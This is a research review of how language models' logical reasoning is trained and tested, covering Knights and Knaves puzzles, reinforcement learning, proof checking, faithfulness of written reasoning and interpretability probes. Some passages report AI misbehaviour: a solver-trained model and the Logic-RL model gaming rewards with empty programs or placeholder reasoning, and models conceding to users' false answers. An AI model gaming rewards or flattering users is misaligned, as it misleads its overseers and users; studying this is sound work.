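Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, found that Qwen2.5-7B, a close relative of the *Logic-RL* model, scored 5% on the 2024 AIME and 22% on the AMC. From those starting points, *Logic-RL*'s reported gains would raise the scores to about 11% and 31%. When Yang and colleagues trained their model on mathematics problems instead of logic puzzles, it reached 13% to 16% on the AIME and 47% to 50% on the AMC.

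The *Logic-RL* gains may be real, but they don't show that skill in deduction carried over to other tasks. Training also taught the model to write longer replies, check them and state its answer clearly, which would help with almost any problem. Comparing it with a model that learned the same habits from another task would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers say it remains to be seen whether the results extend to realistic mathematics and coding problems.

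Later experiments found little transfer to mathematics. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on Knights and Knaves alone. Its puzzle score rose from 31% to 38%, and its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 82.0% to 83.8%. The mathematics gain is within the noise, since the same model scored 83.1% before this training in another of their comparisons. Its science score rose more clearly, from 34.9% to 41.0%. Training on mathematics raised the puzzle score by only two points.

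*SAT-RL*, a 2026 training method that uses satisfiability problems, had almost no effect on mathematics either. Qwen3.5-9B gave the right answer in 208 of 240 attempts on the 2025 AIME before training and 212 afterwards. This is weaker evidence about the effect of practising deduction than the result from Zhu and colleagues, because the model had little room to improve and the method trains models to use solver programs.

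### Training on several tasks

Zhu and colleagues also trained their model on mathematics, science, coding and Knights and Knaves, either mixing the tasks or teaching them one after another. The model's puzzle score depended heavily on which method they used.

| Training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 31% |
| Four tasks mixed | 34% | 37% |
| One task after another | 9% | 43% |

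Fine-tuning on one task after another erased much of the model's skill at the puzzles. Fine-tuning on science alone lowered the puzzle score to 10%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to how each method changes the network. Reinforcement learning made small changes that pointed in nearly unrelated directions for different tasks, while the changes from fine-tuning overlapped and sometimes opposed one another.

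The fine-tuning changes were also about 250 times larger on average, so gentler fine-tuning might have done less damage. The result still matters for comparing models, because a low score on these puzzles can mean that later training on something else erased a skill the model once had.

### Rewards for each step

Rewarding only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a valid deduction, so several groups also use solver programs to reward the steps. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, the model writes each step in words and as a formula, and the solver Z3 checks the formula. A step counts as novel if it follows from the puzzle's statements but not from the earlier steps alone, and doesn't just restate a clue.

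In Mondorf and Plank's puzzle about Greeny, Bluey and Pinky from the start of this report, a solution might contain these steps in order.

| Step | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Pinky is a knave | novel |
| Greeny is a knight | novel |
| Greeny or Bluey is a knight | valid, but it already follows from the previous step |
| Pinky is a knight or a knave | true in any puzzle, so it adds nothing |
| Bluey is a knave | contradicts the puzzle |

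A correct final answer earns 0.60. Novel steps earn up to 0.40, steps consistent with the final answer earn 0.30, and contradictions subtract up to 0.15. If the final answer is wrong, the model gets only half the credit for its steps.

The researchers trained four small models on just 300 puzzles with two to eight characters and tested them on 700 new ones.

| Model | Untrained | Rewards for answers | Step rewards without novelty | Full method |
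|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.3% | 73.6% | 78.6% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 55.3% | 76.6% | 82.9% | 88.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 57.9% | 81.4% | 83.6% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0% | 77.1% | 87.1% | 93.1% |

With 700 test puzzles, gains of 8 to 16 points over answer rewards are too large to be explained by sampling error. However, the model itself translates the puzzle's statements into formulas, and if it mistranslates one, the solver checks the steps against the wrong puzzle. The reward for the final answer partly corrects for this, since a mistranslation usually leads to a wrong answer.

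Chen and colleagues first asked their model for complete formal proofs, but a model of that size could rarely write them. They then asked for a list of short steps, each with its conclusion, the rule it used and the earlier steps it depended on, and had a program check every step. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 if all the steps passed and 0.3 otherwise.

On eight-character puzzles, training with checked steps raised accuracy only from 94% to 97%, because reinforcement learning on answers alone had left little room for improvement. The share of solutions with both a correct answer and valid reasoning, as judged by a language model, rose from 48% to 81%. After training on answers alone, about half of the correct answers came with reasoning that the judge rejected.

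### Solvers as tools, and learning to abstain

*SAT-RL* trains a model to use a solver for the search. It fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of solver programs, then applied reinforcement learning on 1,575 puzzles from Wei and colleagues' *SATBench*. The model received one point for the right answer and another if its formula was logically equivalent to the one underlying the puzzle's story.

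Accuracy on 525 yes-or-no test puzzles rose from 14.1% to 97.2% with training. The starting score is misleading because guessing gets about half of the puzzles right, but the untrained model gave a readable answer less than 20% of the time. A fairer comparison is with the same model after ordinary training with a code tool, which scored 83.5%.

When the developers removed the reward for an equivalent formula, the model learned to write programs that only loaded the solver and printed a message, which earned the small reward for code that runs. Its accuracy was still 91.2%, but only 80.6% of its formulas matched the puzzles. Even the 97.2% score with the full reward mainly measures how well the model translates puzzles into logic, as in other tests that allow a solver.

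*SAT-RL* also gives no points for "I don't know" and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer, so blind guessing on a yes-or-no question loses points on average. Mohamadi, Wang and Li use the same idea in *Honesty over Accuracy*, where they call it reinforced hesitation and test it on Knights and Knaves. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −λ. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering scores p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ).

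| Penalty λ | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 19 | 95% |

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing always has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The *Logic-RL* rewards encourage guessing even more, because they penalize a wrong answer less than a missing one. Mohamadi and colleagues found that models trained with heavier penalties for wrong answers abstained more often.

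This training can make a model more useful while lowering its score on an ordinary test. Suppose a model has a 43% chance of solving any given eight-character puzzle. With a penalty of 1, it should abstain on all of them, and would score 0% under exact-match scoring. A model of equal ability that always answered would score 43%. A test that counts abstentions separately from mistakes would show the difference between the two models.

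### What practice does to the test

Researchers now routinely train models on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Yang and colleagues reused the puzzles and rewards from *Logic-RL* to compare training methods. They called the puzzles an "ideal choice" for this, partly because scores rise gradually over many rounds of training. Reasoning Gym also supplies the puzzles for training.

A high score on new puzzles may therefore reflect practice on that type of puzzle. In *Logic-RL*, training on fewer than 5,000 puzzles was enough for a small model to outscore DeepSeek-R1 on the smaller puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 is much stronger in general, so the difference in scores reflects practice more than reasoning ability.

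A model that solves new puzzles larger than any it trained on has gained a real skill through practice, as people do. But the small gains in mathematics mean that a high puzzle score is weak evidence of skill at other kinds of deduction.

Outsiders usually can't tell how much a commercial model's score reflects practice, because companies seldom list the tasks they train on. Testers can look for signs of practice by adding problems that common training sets leave out, such as puzzles with no solution, statements nested several levels deep, or puzzles about someone else's deductions. If a model solves nearly every standard puzzle but does much worse on variants that need no more steps, practice is a likely explanation for its high score.

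## Checking the written reasoning and proofs

A model can reach the right answer through invalid steps, or a wrong answer through one slip in an otherwise sound argument. Exact-match scoring checks only the final answer, so it misses both cases, which are common enough to matter. In the training experiment by Chen and colleagues, for example, a second model judged the reasoning invalid for about half of the correct answers from a small model trained only on answers.

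Nwadike and colleagues argue that testers should judge the written steps as well as the answer, because accuracy alone doesn't show why a model fails. They propose checking whether the steps are valid, meaning each one follows from what came before, and whether they are faithful, meaning they reflect how the model got its answer. If a model recalled an answer and then wrote a correct textbook argument for it, the argument would be valid but not faithful.

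For a single Knights and Knaves puzzle, a model's written steps add little, since anyone can check the answer against the statements. The steps matter more for predicting how the model will do on other puzzles. They also matter for answers that can't be confirmed with a single example, such as "these rules contradict each other".

### Examining GPT-4 by hand

An early example of this approach is *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023), a position paper about the model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Arkoudas gave the model 21 short problems, read its explanations and questioned it about them. Most of the problems were new, and Arkoudas reworded the others to make them harder to recognise. GPT-4 solved none of the 21, and Arkoudas concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning".

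One problem used the basic logical rule that if P implies Q, and Q is false of some object a, then P is also false of a. Arkoudas asked GPT-4 for a counterexample, which can't exist. It gave "even" for P, "positive" for Q and −2 for a. Its answer included the fact that some even numbers are negative, which means that P does not imply Q, but still presented the case as a solution. After more questions, it answered that there might be no counterexample. When Arkoudas asked for a proof one way or the other, it gave a new counterexample, which was also wrong.

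Another problem concerned two statements, "each thing is P if and only if it is Q" and "everything is P if and only if everything is Q". They are not equivalent. If P is "even" and Q is "odd", then for the whole numbers the second statement is true, because both of its halves are false, but the first is false. GPT-4 claimed to prove that the statements are equivalent. Its proof assumed that an arbitrary number was P and inferred that every number was P. GPT-4 withdrew this step when Arkoudas asked about it, then used it again in its next proof.

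GPT-4 also had to colour six points red or green so that no two connected points had the same colour. Three of the points are connected to one another, so two colours aren't enough. GPT-4 wrote that every point was connected to every other, which was false and would have required six colours, and then gave a solution with two. It failed twice more with three colours, although that version is easy to solve because exactly three pairs of points are not connected, and each pair can have its own colour.

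These transcripts are good evidence of faulty steps, which no accuracy score would have revealed. They are weaker evidence for the general conclusion, because Arkoudas chose the problems and 21 failures don't show how often GPT-4 would fail on others. The paper has no counts from repeated runs, though Arkoudas says the errors tended to recur.

Arkoudas distinguishes slips from a lack of competence in response to the objection that people also make mistakes. A careless person corrects a slip when somebody asks about it, whereas GPT-4 repeated its errors. But GPT-4 tended to treat questions as complaints. When Arkoudas asked it to explain why its first case met the condition, it replied, "You are correct", although he had not asserted anything. It may therefore have changed its position in some cases to agree with the questioner.

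Later models do far better on problems of this kind. In 2026, Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on lists of abstract formulas, some of which encoded colouring problems. The model recognised the colouring problem in more than a dozen cases. In one, it found four points that were all connected to one another and showed that three colours were not enough. GPT-4 had missed the same argument for three points and two colours, even though the problem explicitly described the points and connections.

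### Sorting the mistakes on TruthQuest

Mondorf and Plank looked for patterns in how models fail on TruthQuest, their set of Knights and Knaves puzzles. They took 360 replies from Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, two open models that solved few of the puzzles. Two trained students read all the replies and marked six kinds of error. The examples below refer to the puzzle in which Pinky says "Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave".

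| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Repeating a statement wrongly | Reporting that Bluey called the other two knaves |
| Taking every statement as true | Concluding from Pinky's remark that Greeny is a knight |
| Misunderstanding lying | Assuming that knaves tell the truth, or that knights talk only about knights |
| Misunderstanding a logical word | Missing some of the ways in which Pinky's "and" statement can be false |
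| Giving no justification | Declaring Greeny a knave without a reason |
| Contradicting an earlier conclusion | Calling Greeny a knight and later a knave, without comment |

Mondorf and Plank call the last kind "unfaithfulness", but their term is narrower than the faithfulness that Nwadike and colleagues want to test, because a model can write consistent reasoning that has nothing to do with how it found the answer.

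The smaller model made many kinds of error and often misunderstood what lying means. Mondorf and Plank give an example of a reply to another puzzle, in which A says that if C is a truth-teller then so is D, B says that C and A are liars, C says that D and B are liars, and D says that B is a truth-teller and C a liar. In the only solution, C is the one truth-teller. The reply states that B's claim "is true only if B is a liar", which contradicts the rules of the puzzle. It concludes that only A and D are truth-tellers, which is wrong for three of the four characters.

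Llama 3 70B, when its prompt included four worked examples, mostly made a different mistake. It understood that a speaker might be lying, but it failed to work out what follows from a false statement. If Pinky is a knave, the statement "Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave" is false, which leaves three possibilities:

- Greeny and Bluey are both knights.
- Greeny and Bluey are both knaves.
- Greeny is a knave and Bluey is a knight.

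A solver who takes both halves of the statement to be false keeps only the last possibility. Greeny would then be a knave, but Greeny's claim that Pinky is a knave would be true, which is a contradiction. Supposing that Pinky is a knight also leads to a contradiction, so this solver would wrongly conclude that the puzzle has no solution, even if every other step were correct.

The change in errors is a sign of progress, because a model can only make mistakes in working out the consequences of a lie once its reasoning includes the possibility that the speaker is lying.

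How far these labels can be trusted depends on how well the judges agreed, which Mondorf and Plank measured with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The two students reached 0.70. GPT-4, which labelled 9,600 replies for about $250, reached only 0.34 when compared with the students on single replies. If each judge found an error in half of the replies, these values would mean agreement on 85% and 67% of them, compared with 50% by chance.

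GPT-4 was much better at estimating how common each kind of error was overall. The correlations between its distributions and the students' ranged from 0.67 to 0.96. A model used as a judge can therefore support a claim about which errors are typical, but its judgment of any one reply is unreliable. Chen and colleagues and others use newer judges, which may be better, but their agreement with people needs the same check.

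### Proofs that a program can check

If a model writes its argument in a formal language, a program can check every step and no judge has to interpret the text. Arkoudas and Batzoglou built their benchmark, ProofGrid, on this idea, using small proof languages that a short prompt can describe in full. In its 15 tasks, models write proofs, find errors in them, or restore missing parts. The researchers tested 24 models, released from late 2024 onwards. The formulas are made of meaningless letters, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

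One problem in the simplest writing task is to prove that a conclusion follows from four assumptions. The proof below follows the argument the researchers describe and uses ordinary notation, where ∨ means "or" and ⇒ means "if … then".

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (A ⇒ ¬(E ∨ ¬C)) ∨ (¬B ∧ (C ∨ E)) | assumption |
| 2 | (E ∧ ¬E) ∨ (B ⇒ F) | assumption |
| 3 | E | assumption |
| 4 | B | assumption |
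| 5 | B ∨ C | from 4 |
| 6 | B ⇒ F | from 2, because E ∧ ¬E is impossible |
| 7 | F | from 4 and 6 |
| 8 | A ⇒ ¬(E ∨ ¬C) | from 1 and 4, because the other half of line 1 needs B to be false |
| 9 | ¬A | from 3 and 8, because A would make E false |
| 10 | (B ∨ C) ∧ (B ⇒ (F ∧ ¬A)) | from 5, 7 and 9 |

A proof in the benchmark's language is longer, because each line may take only a small step, such as extracting the left half of an "and" statement. Gemini 2.5 Pro described this argument correctly in words, but its formal proof failed near the start. The assumptions form one long "and" statement, which the language splits into the first assumption and all the rest, but Gemini split it in a different place.

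To separate slips like this from bad logic, Arkoudas and Batzoglou wrote a second, more lenient checker. It repairs brackets and semicolons, ignores double negations and allows the left and right halves of a statement to be mixed up. It still rejects any step whose conclusion does not follow. The lenient checker raised GPT-4.1's score from 23% to 35%, DeepSeek 3.1's from 26% to 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60% to 94%. The scores given earlier are from the lenient checker.

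| Model | Simple proofs, strict | Simple proofs, lenient | Hard proofs, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 33% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 57% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 1% |

The lenient scores measure reasoning better, since the strict ones also depend on how well a model follows an unfamiliar notation. Even so, the simple task is easy, because three quarters of its 400 problems involve at most three letters and so allow no more assignments of true and false than a three-character Knights and Knaves puzzle.

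o4-mini did well on Scholz's Knights and Knaves puzzles but wrote an acceptable proof for only 57% of the simple problems. This shows that a model can score high on answers and poorly on proofs. The tasks differ in several ways, so it doesn't prove that o4-mini's puzzle answers came from bad reasoning.

### Why some proofs are hard

The hard task has 300 problems and an even smaller language, in which a line may follow from up to five formulas and need not name a rule. Notation causes fewer failures here, though some models still make many syntax errors. On one problem, four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, found the same eight-step proof, which was shorter than the one an automatic prover produced.

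Scores vary enormously between types of problem. The leading models solve nearly all problems of the easiest type, which need a long but direct chain of inferences. In one of the hard types, the contradiction appears only when the solver combines all the formulas. A very small version would be three islanders, A, B and C, where A and B are of different types, B and C are of different types, and C and A are of different types. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but not all three. In the arithmetic from the start of this report, they are:

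a + b = 1, b + c = 1, c + a = 1

Adding the left sides gives 0, because each letter appears twice, and adding the right sides gives 1. The same argument applies to the benchmark's problems, but they are written as many ordinary logical formulas, so a model has to notice that parity matters before it can use the argument. Another hard type requires a counting argument, because some formulas together require at least a certain number of letters to be true and others allow only a smaller number. Every model solved fewer than 40% of those problems.

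Arkoudas and Batzoglou infer that models are good at local contradictions and bad at ones that depend on the whole problem. The pattern supports this, and problem size doesn't explain it, because some of the easier types are larger. But SAT solvers that work by combining clauses struggle with the same types, so the weakness isn't unique to language models.

ProofGrid also gives models proofs and asks them to find the first error, if there is one. In the version with long proofs, 53 of the 300 contain an error, so a model that approved every proof would score 82%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% and GPT-5.2 scored 84%. GPT-5.2 found the error in only 64% of the faulty proofs, so much of its overall score comes from the correct ones.

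GPT-4o had the opposite problem. It scored 18% when only its verdicts counted, and not whether it found the right line. Since 18% of the proofs were faulty, it must have rejected almost every proof. A model like this would be useless for judging other models' reasoning, however convincing its individual criticisms sounded.

### Steps that models reject when asked separately

Many of the errors in the hard proofs are elementary. In one proof, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15". Gemini 3.1 Pro derived A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10", which uses the implication in the wrong direction. Another assumption in the same problem would have justified that step, so Gemini may have confused the two assumptions, but many other errors can't be explained this way.

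Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested whether nine leading models could recognize their own logical errors. They collected every hard proof in which a model had made such an error, picked one bad step from each, 928 in all, and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all 928 steps and rated the errors as easy to spot, with averages between 1.15 and 1.74 on a scale from 1 (trivial) to 5 (very hard).

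Every step in this test was wrong, so a model that always said "no" would also have scored 100%. But the models backed their verdicts with counterexamples, and a valid step has none, so the result is good evidence that the models could judge these steps correctly.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou call the mismatch "epistemic instability". They propose an Epistemic Stability Index, which scores from 0 to 1 how well a model's judgments in one task agree with its judgments in another. For example, it can compare the steps in a model's proofs with the model's separate verdicts on the same steps. Accuracy can't measure this, because a model could have high accuracy on both tasks and still contradict itself between them.

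They attribute the mismatch to a failure to apply local knowledge under the load of writing a long proof. Their counts suggest another cause as well. Claude Opus 4.5 made about 1,659 logical errors, all in just 91 of its 300 proofs, an average of 18 per faulty proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 17 errors in each of its 61 faulty proofs, while GPT-5.2 averaged only about two in each of its 58.

Opus 4.5's errors were concentrated in relatively few proofs. This looks more like a model that kept writing without having found a proof than one that made occasional slips. The researchers also report that o3 omitted the proof for one problem, with a note that the problem was too complex. Asking models to recheck each step separately would probably catch most of these errors, but it would not supply the missing proofs.

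### Is the written reasoning what produced the answer?

A program can establish that the written steps are valid, but not that they are faithful to how the model reached its answer, because the network computes with numbers and the text it writes is only part of that process.

There is strong evidence that writing at length helps models solve logic puzzles. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) gave two models hard zebra puzzles, first with reasoning switched off and then with it set to the maximum. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 24.4% without reasoning and 98.1% with it, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 69.9% to 100%. This fits the argument from Nwadike and colleagues that a network can't carry out a search of unlimited length without writing down intermediate results. On puzzles like these, the written text must contribute to finding the solution.

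A sentence in a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily describe a step the model used. In the experiments described earlier, the GPT-4o mini that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on answers alone solved new puzzles without writing any steps, so whatever method it used was entirely inside the network. The *Logic-RL* model sometimes earned rewards with placeholder text where its reasoning should have been.

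Zhang and colleagues labelled 100 TruthQuest replies by hand for each of their strategy prompts. With no instruction, Phi-4 used supposition in 88% of its replies and built a chain of deductions in 12%. When told to build a chain of deductions, it did so in 61%. Yet, as reported earlier, its accuracy hardly changed. Perhaps all the strategies work equally well on these puzzles, or perhaps the instruction changed how Phi-4 presented its reasoning more than how it reached its answers. The accuracy figures fit both explanations.

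Another way to study written reasoning is to convert it into a graph, as Berdoz and colleagues did with the reasoning of open models on grid puzzles. Each point in a graph is a claim, such as "the cell in row 3, column 4 is 9", and each arrow runs from a claim to one that the model derived from it. Puzzle software checked whether the claims were true, and a language model supplied the arrows, with some checking by hand.

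Two replies from Qwen3 235B to the same puzzle show what this adds. Both were correct, but one moved fairly directly towards the solution while the other wandered through many claims that it never used. Berdoz and colleagues measure the difference with an efficiency score:

η = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

V is the number of claims in the reply, and C is the number needed to state the solution. H is the entropy of the reasoning, which measures how widely the reasoning is spread over the claims. If the reasoning is spread evenly over all the claims, H equals log V and the score is 0. The score is 1 if the reasoning is spread evenly over only the C claims of the solution. If a reply has 100 claims, the solution needs 10, and the reasoning is spread evenly over 50, the score is log 2 / log 10, or about 0.30.

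The more efficient replies also had a larger share of true claims, and their first error tended to come later. Longer replies mostly contained more checking of a solution the model had already stated. This checking can't have produced the solution, though it may have caught mistakes in it. A reader who judges effort by length would be partly counting this checking.

None of these studies tests faithfulness directly. A tester could do so by changing one step in the middle of a written solution and letting the model continue. In the Greeny puzzle, the tester might replace "Pinky is a knave" with "Pinky is a knight". If the model continued without comment and still gave the original answer, the written steps could not have been determining it. The tester would also have to read the rest of the text, because a model could legitimately reach the same answer by noticing the error and correcting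 it.

### Keeping a correct deduction under pressure

A model that has worked out an answer should keep it when a user insists on a false one, unless the user offers a reason. Yang and colleagues tested this on eight models with reasoning switched off. Each model first answered a question with no hint of what the user thought. The user then pushed a wrong answer three times, more firmly each time. The 200 items included facts, opinions and personal choices, but the logic puzzles are the most informative about deduction.

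The researchers wrote 12 pairs of questions about zebra puzzles. Both questions in a pair used the same puzzle, but the wrong answer that the user pushed was harder to disprove in one than in the other. A solver program measured this difficulty by counting the fewest clues needed to disprove the answer. In the Greeny puzzle, for example, the claim "Bluey is a knave" takes two statements to disprove. Greeny's statement implies that Greeny and Pinky are of different types, and Pinky's implies that they are of the same type if Bluey is a knave. Either statement alone is consistent with the claim.

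The models ended up adopting the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough and in 48.0% when 12 or 16 were needed. All eight models gave in more often on the harder question of each pair.

Models might make these concessions to please the user after deducing the right answer, or because they never deduced it. To distinguish these cases, Yang and colleagues judged whether a model could solve a question from its first answers in other conversations about that question. They counted the question as solvable for that model if at least 80% of those answers were right, and as unsolvable if at most 20% were. On the harder puzzles, models gave in during 3.5% of conversations about questions they could solve (11 of 310) and 35.5% of conversations about questions they could not (114 of 321).

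So the models rarely gave up an answer they could reliably reach. Most of the concessions came from models that had no sound answer and adopted the user's. That fault is more forgivable, but the model is still agreeing with a claim it has not verified. It would be more useful for the model to admit that it could not solve the puzzle.

With reasoning at the maximum, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did not adopt a wrong answer in any conversation about a puzzle or a system of equations. Claude Sonnet 5's result leaves out some of the largest problems because its replies exceeded the 64,000-token limit. In the conversations about hard puzzles that it completed at both reasoning settings, the share in which it conceded fell by about 8 percentage points, compared with 19 in the overall figures. Only these two models took this part of the test, so others might still give in.

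How the user argued hardly mattered. Across all items, simply repeating the wrong answer worked slightly better than adding a fallacy or an emotional appeal, and 84% of the concessions that lasted to the end of the conversation came right after the first push.

This complicates the kind of questioning that Arkoudas used on GPT-4. A model that retracts a bad step under questioning may have found the error, or it may only be deferring to the questioner. Testers can tell the difference by sometimes challenging correct steps.

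## What happens inside the network

A model's written steps may not reflect how it reached its answer, so some researchers examine the network's internal computations instead. This requires models they can run themselves, so the evidence comes mostly from small open models.

### Layers, activations and probes

A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, which processes each token's numbers separately.

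A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the text from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. It typically multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and predicts "true" if the total passes a threshold. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. A probe might detect whether a character's name starts with a vowel, which has no bearing on who is lying. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

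### A probe for true and false conclusions

Xie and colleagues probed copies of Llama 3 8B that they had fine-tuned on puzzles and answers, without worked steps. In one puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight or Ethan is a knave, and Ethan says that Oliver is a knight. Both are knights. The researchers added a conclusion to the puzzle's text, either true ("Ethan is a knight") or false ("Ethan is a knave").

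Researchers collected 200 true and 200 false examples for each puzzle size and fitted a separate probe to each layer's MLP output. They averaged the results over seven copies of the model, each fine-tuned on a different puzzle size. Probe accuracy generally rose with depth and was nearly perfect around the 14th and 15th layers. For puzzles with more characters, accuracy passed 85% at a later layer. Before fine-tuning, it was usually below 90%.

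The near-perfect figure is weak evidence by itself because it is training accuracy, measured on the examples used to fit the probe. A straight line can separate three points in a plane however they are labelled, unless the points lie on one line. Similarly, a probe with 4,096 inputs can usually separate 400 points under any labelling, even a random one. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a test on held-out examples or with random labels.

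The comparison with the untuned model still supports part of the result. Both models supplied 400 points with 4,096 numbers each, so the number of dimensions can't explain why the fine-tuned model did better. Probe-fitting programs usually penalise large weights and stop after a set number of steps, so they fit groups that are far apart more easily. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have moved the model's representations of true and false conclusions further apart.

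Fine-tuning might also have made differences between activations larger in general, which would make any labels easier to fit. Fitting the probes to random labels would test this, and testing the original probes on new puzzles would show whether they detect truth. Xie and colleagues' interpretation is still plausible, because the fine-tuned copies often solved new puzzles without writing steps, so the network must have computed something about who was lying.

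The finding that larger puzzles need later layers is harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger puzzles take more internal computation, but their text is also longer, which could explain the finding instead. *SPARK* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured a different internal signal, how much activations change when the input is slightly and randomly altered, and found that it depended strongly on prompt length. Comparing puzzles of equal length but different difficulty would separate the two explanations.

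### Testing whether the network uses the information

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) ran a more complete test using Sudoku in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. They trained an eight-layer network on the solving steps of 2.7 million puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of new ones. They fitted probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested the probes on 1,280 others.

Probes for the digit in each Sudoku cell reached only about 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a digit already appeared in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. The network had organised the board by the units that the rules refer to, which probing only the cells would not have revealed.

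They then changed the activations to represent the digit the network was about to place as already present in the cell's row, column and box. The network's first choice changed in 99% of cases. In the layers where the change had the most effect, about three quarters of the new choices were still legal moves, so the intervention had altered the network's representation of the board rather than simply breaking the network.

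This is strong evidence that the network uses the information, though the network is small and only does Sudoku. Shah and Dikkala (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, had earlier trained networks that solved 94% of Sudokus and 92% of zebra puzzles, and used probes to recover the possible values of each cell. Their Sudoku networks learned only from steps in a logical order.

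Researchers could try the same kind of intervention on Xie and colleagues' models. They could shift the activations in the direction that the probe associates with "false" while the model is judging Ethan, and see whether its answer changes.

### Predicting memorisation from activations

Xie and colleagues also used activations to predict which solved puzzles a model had memorised, with the same labels as the text-based classifier described earlier. For Llama 3 8B, they averaged the activations over each puzzle's text and fitted a classifier to each layer. They tested these classifiers on a held-out 20% of the puzzles, which they had not done with the probes.

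On three-character puzzles, the best of these classifiers told the two kinds apart 70% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the text-based classifier on the same model. Activations from the fine-tuned model were more informative than those from the untuned one.

The advantage over the text is uncertain. The training set had 1,000 puzzles of this size, so the held-out part had at most 200. That gives a standard error of about 4 points even if the two kinds are equally common. The 70% is also the best result from many layers, and picking the best of many noisy scores tends to give an overestimate. As described earlier, the labels may also mark difficult puzzles instead of memorised ones.

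Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a more general signal. They subtracted a model's average activations on recall questions, such as the capital of a country, from its average on reasoning questions, such as arithmetic. The resulting direction in activation space separated the two kinds of question in four families of models. Pushing activations towards the reasoning side improved answers to reasoning questions, and pushing them the other way improved recall.

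These interventions are better evidence than a probe alone, but the labels describe types of question, not how the model answers them. A model can solve the same Knights and Knaves puzzle by recall or by deduction, and it is unclear whether its activations along this direction would differ between the two.

Wording may also explain some of the separation. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested a similar distinction on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 400 examples, the same number Xie and colleagues used for their probes. On held-out examples, the probe was 99.75% accurate, while a probe fitted to random labels was 48.75% accurate, about chance. But a classifier given only the words of the questions scored 96%. Hong and colleagues found that their direction worked in both English and Chinese, which is harder to explain by wording.

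Nabi also compared the model with a version that had undergone reinforcement learning. A probe could still separate the questions perfectly, but the direction that separated them had changed greatly. A direction found in one version of a model therefore may not work after further training.

### A circuit for simple inference

A circuit is a small set of network components that together carry out a task. *A Implies B* (2024), by researchers at Google and Purdue University, looks for one in three open models, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. A typical problem gives two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts: A is true, B is false and D is true. The question is whether C is true.

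The model has to write a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, here "A is true". It must find the right rule and the right fact before it writes the first letter, "A", without any written steps, so the researchers studied the network just before it produced that letter.

The researchers asked the same question about E, which makes D the correct first letter. They then reran the original problem with one attention head's output replaced by its output from the altered problem. If this shifted the model's output towards D, that head mattered. Using this test and examining where each head drew its information from, they found four kinds of head in Gemma-2-9B.

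| Heads | Apparent role | Attention on the expected text, in a typical head |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | find the rule that the question is about | over 85% |
| Mover | carry that information to where the answer starts | about 50% |
| Fact-processing | find the relevant fact | about 60% |
| Decision | select the letter to write | about 80% |

The researchers also tested whether these heads were enough. They fixed all the other heads at their outputs from the altered problem and let only 13 heads respond to the original. The model's preference for the correct letter was 94% as strong as in the intact network. When they removed any one of the four groups from the 13, at most 17% of the preference remained, and in three of the four cases the model preferred the wrong letter.

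A more specific test swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't affect the answer. The rule-locating heads use certain information to find a rule, and replacing it with the corresponding information from the swapped version pushed the model towards the wrong rule's answer. This supports the claim that these heads look up rules.

The experiment explains less about logic than readers might infer from the 94%. The altered problem differs only in its question, so the test can't detect parts of the network that do the same work for both questions. The researchers also let the MLPs run normally. For the two smaller models, they used only "or" rules, so getting the first letter is mostly a matter of looking up the right rule and then whichever of its variables is true.

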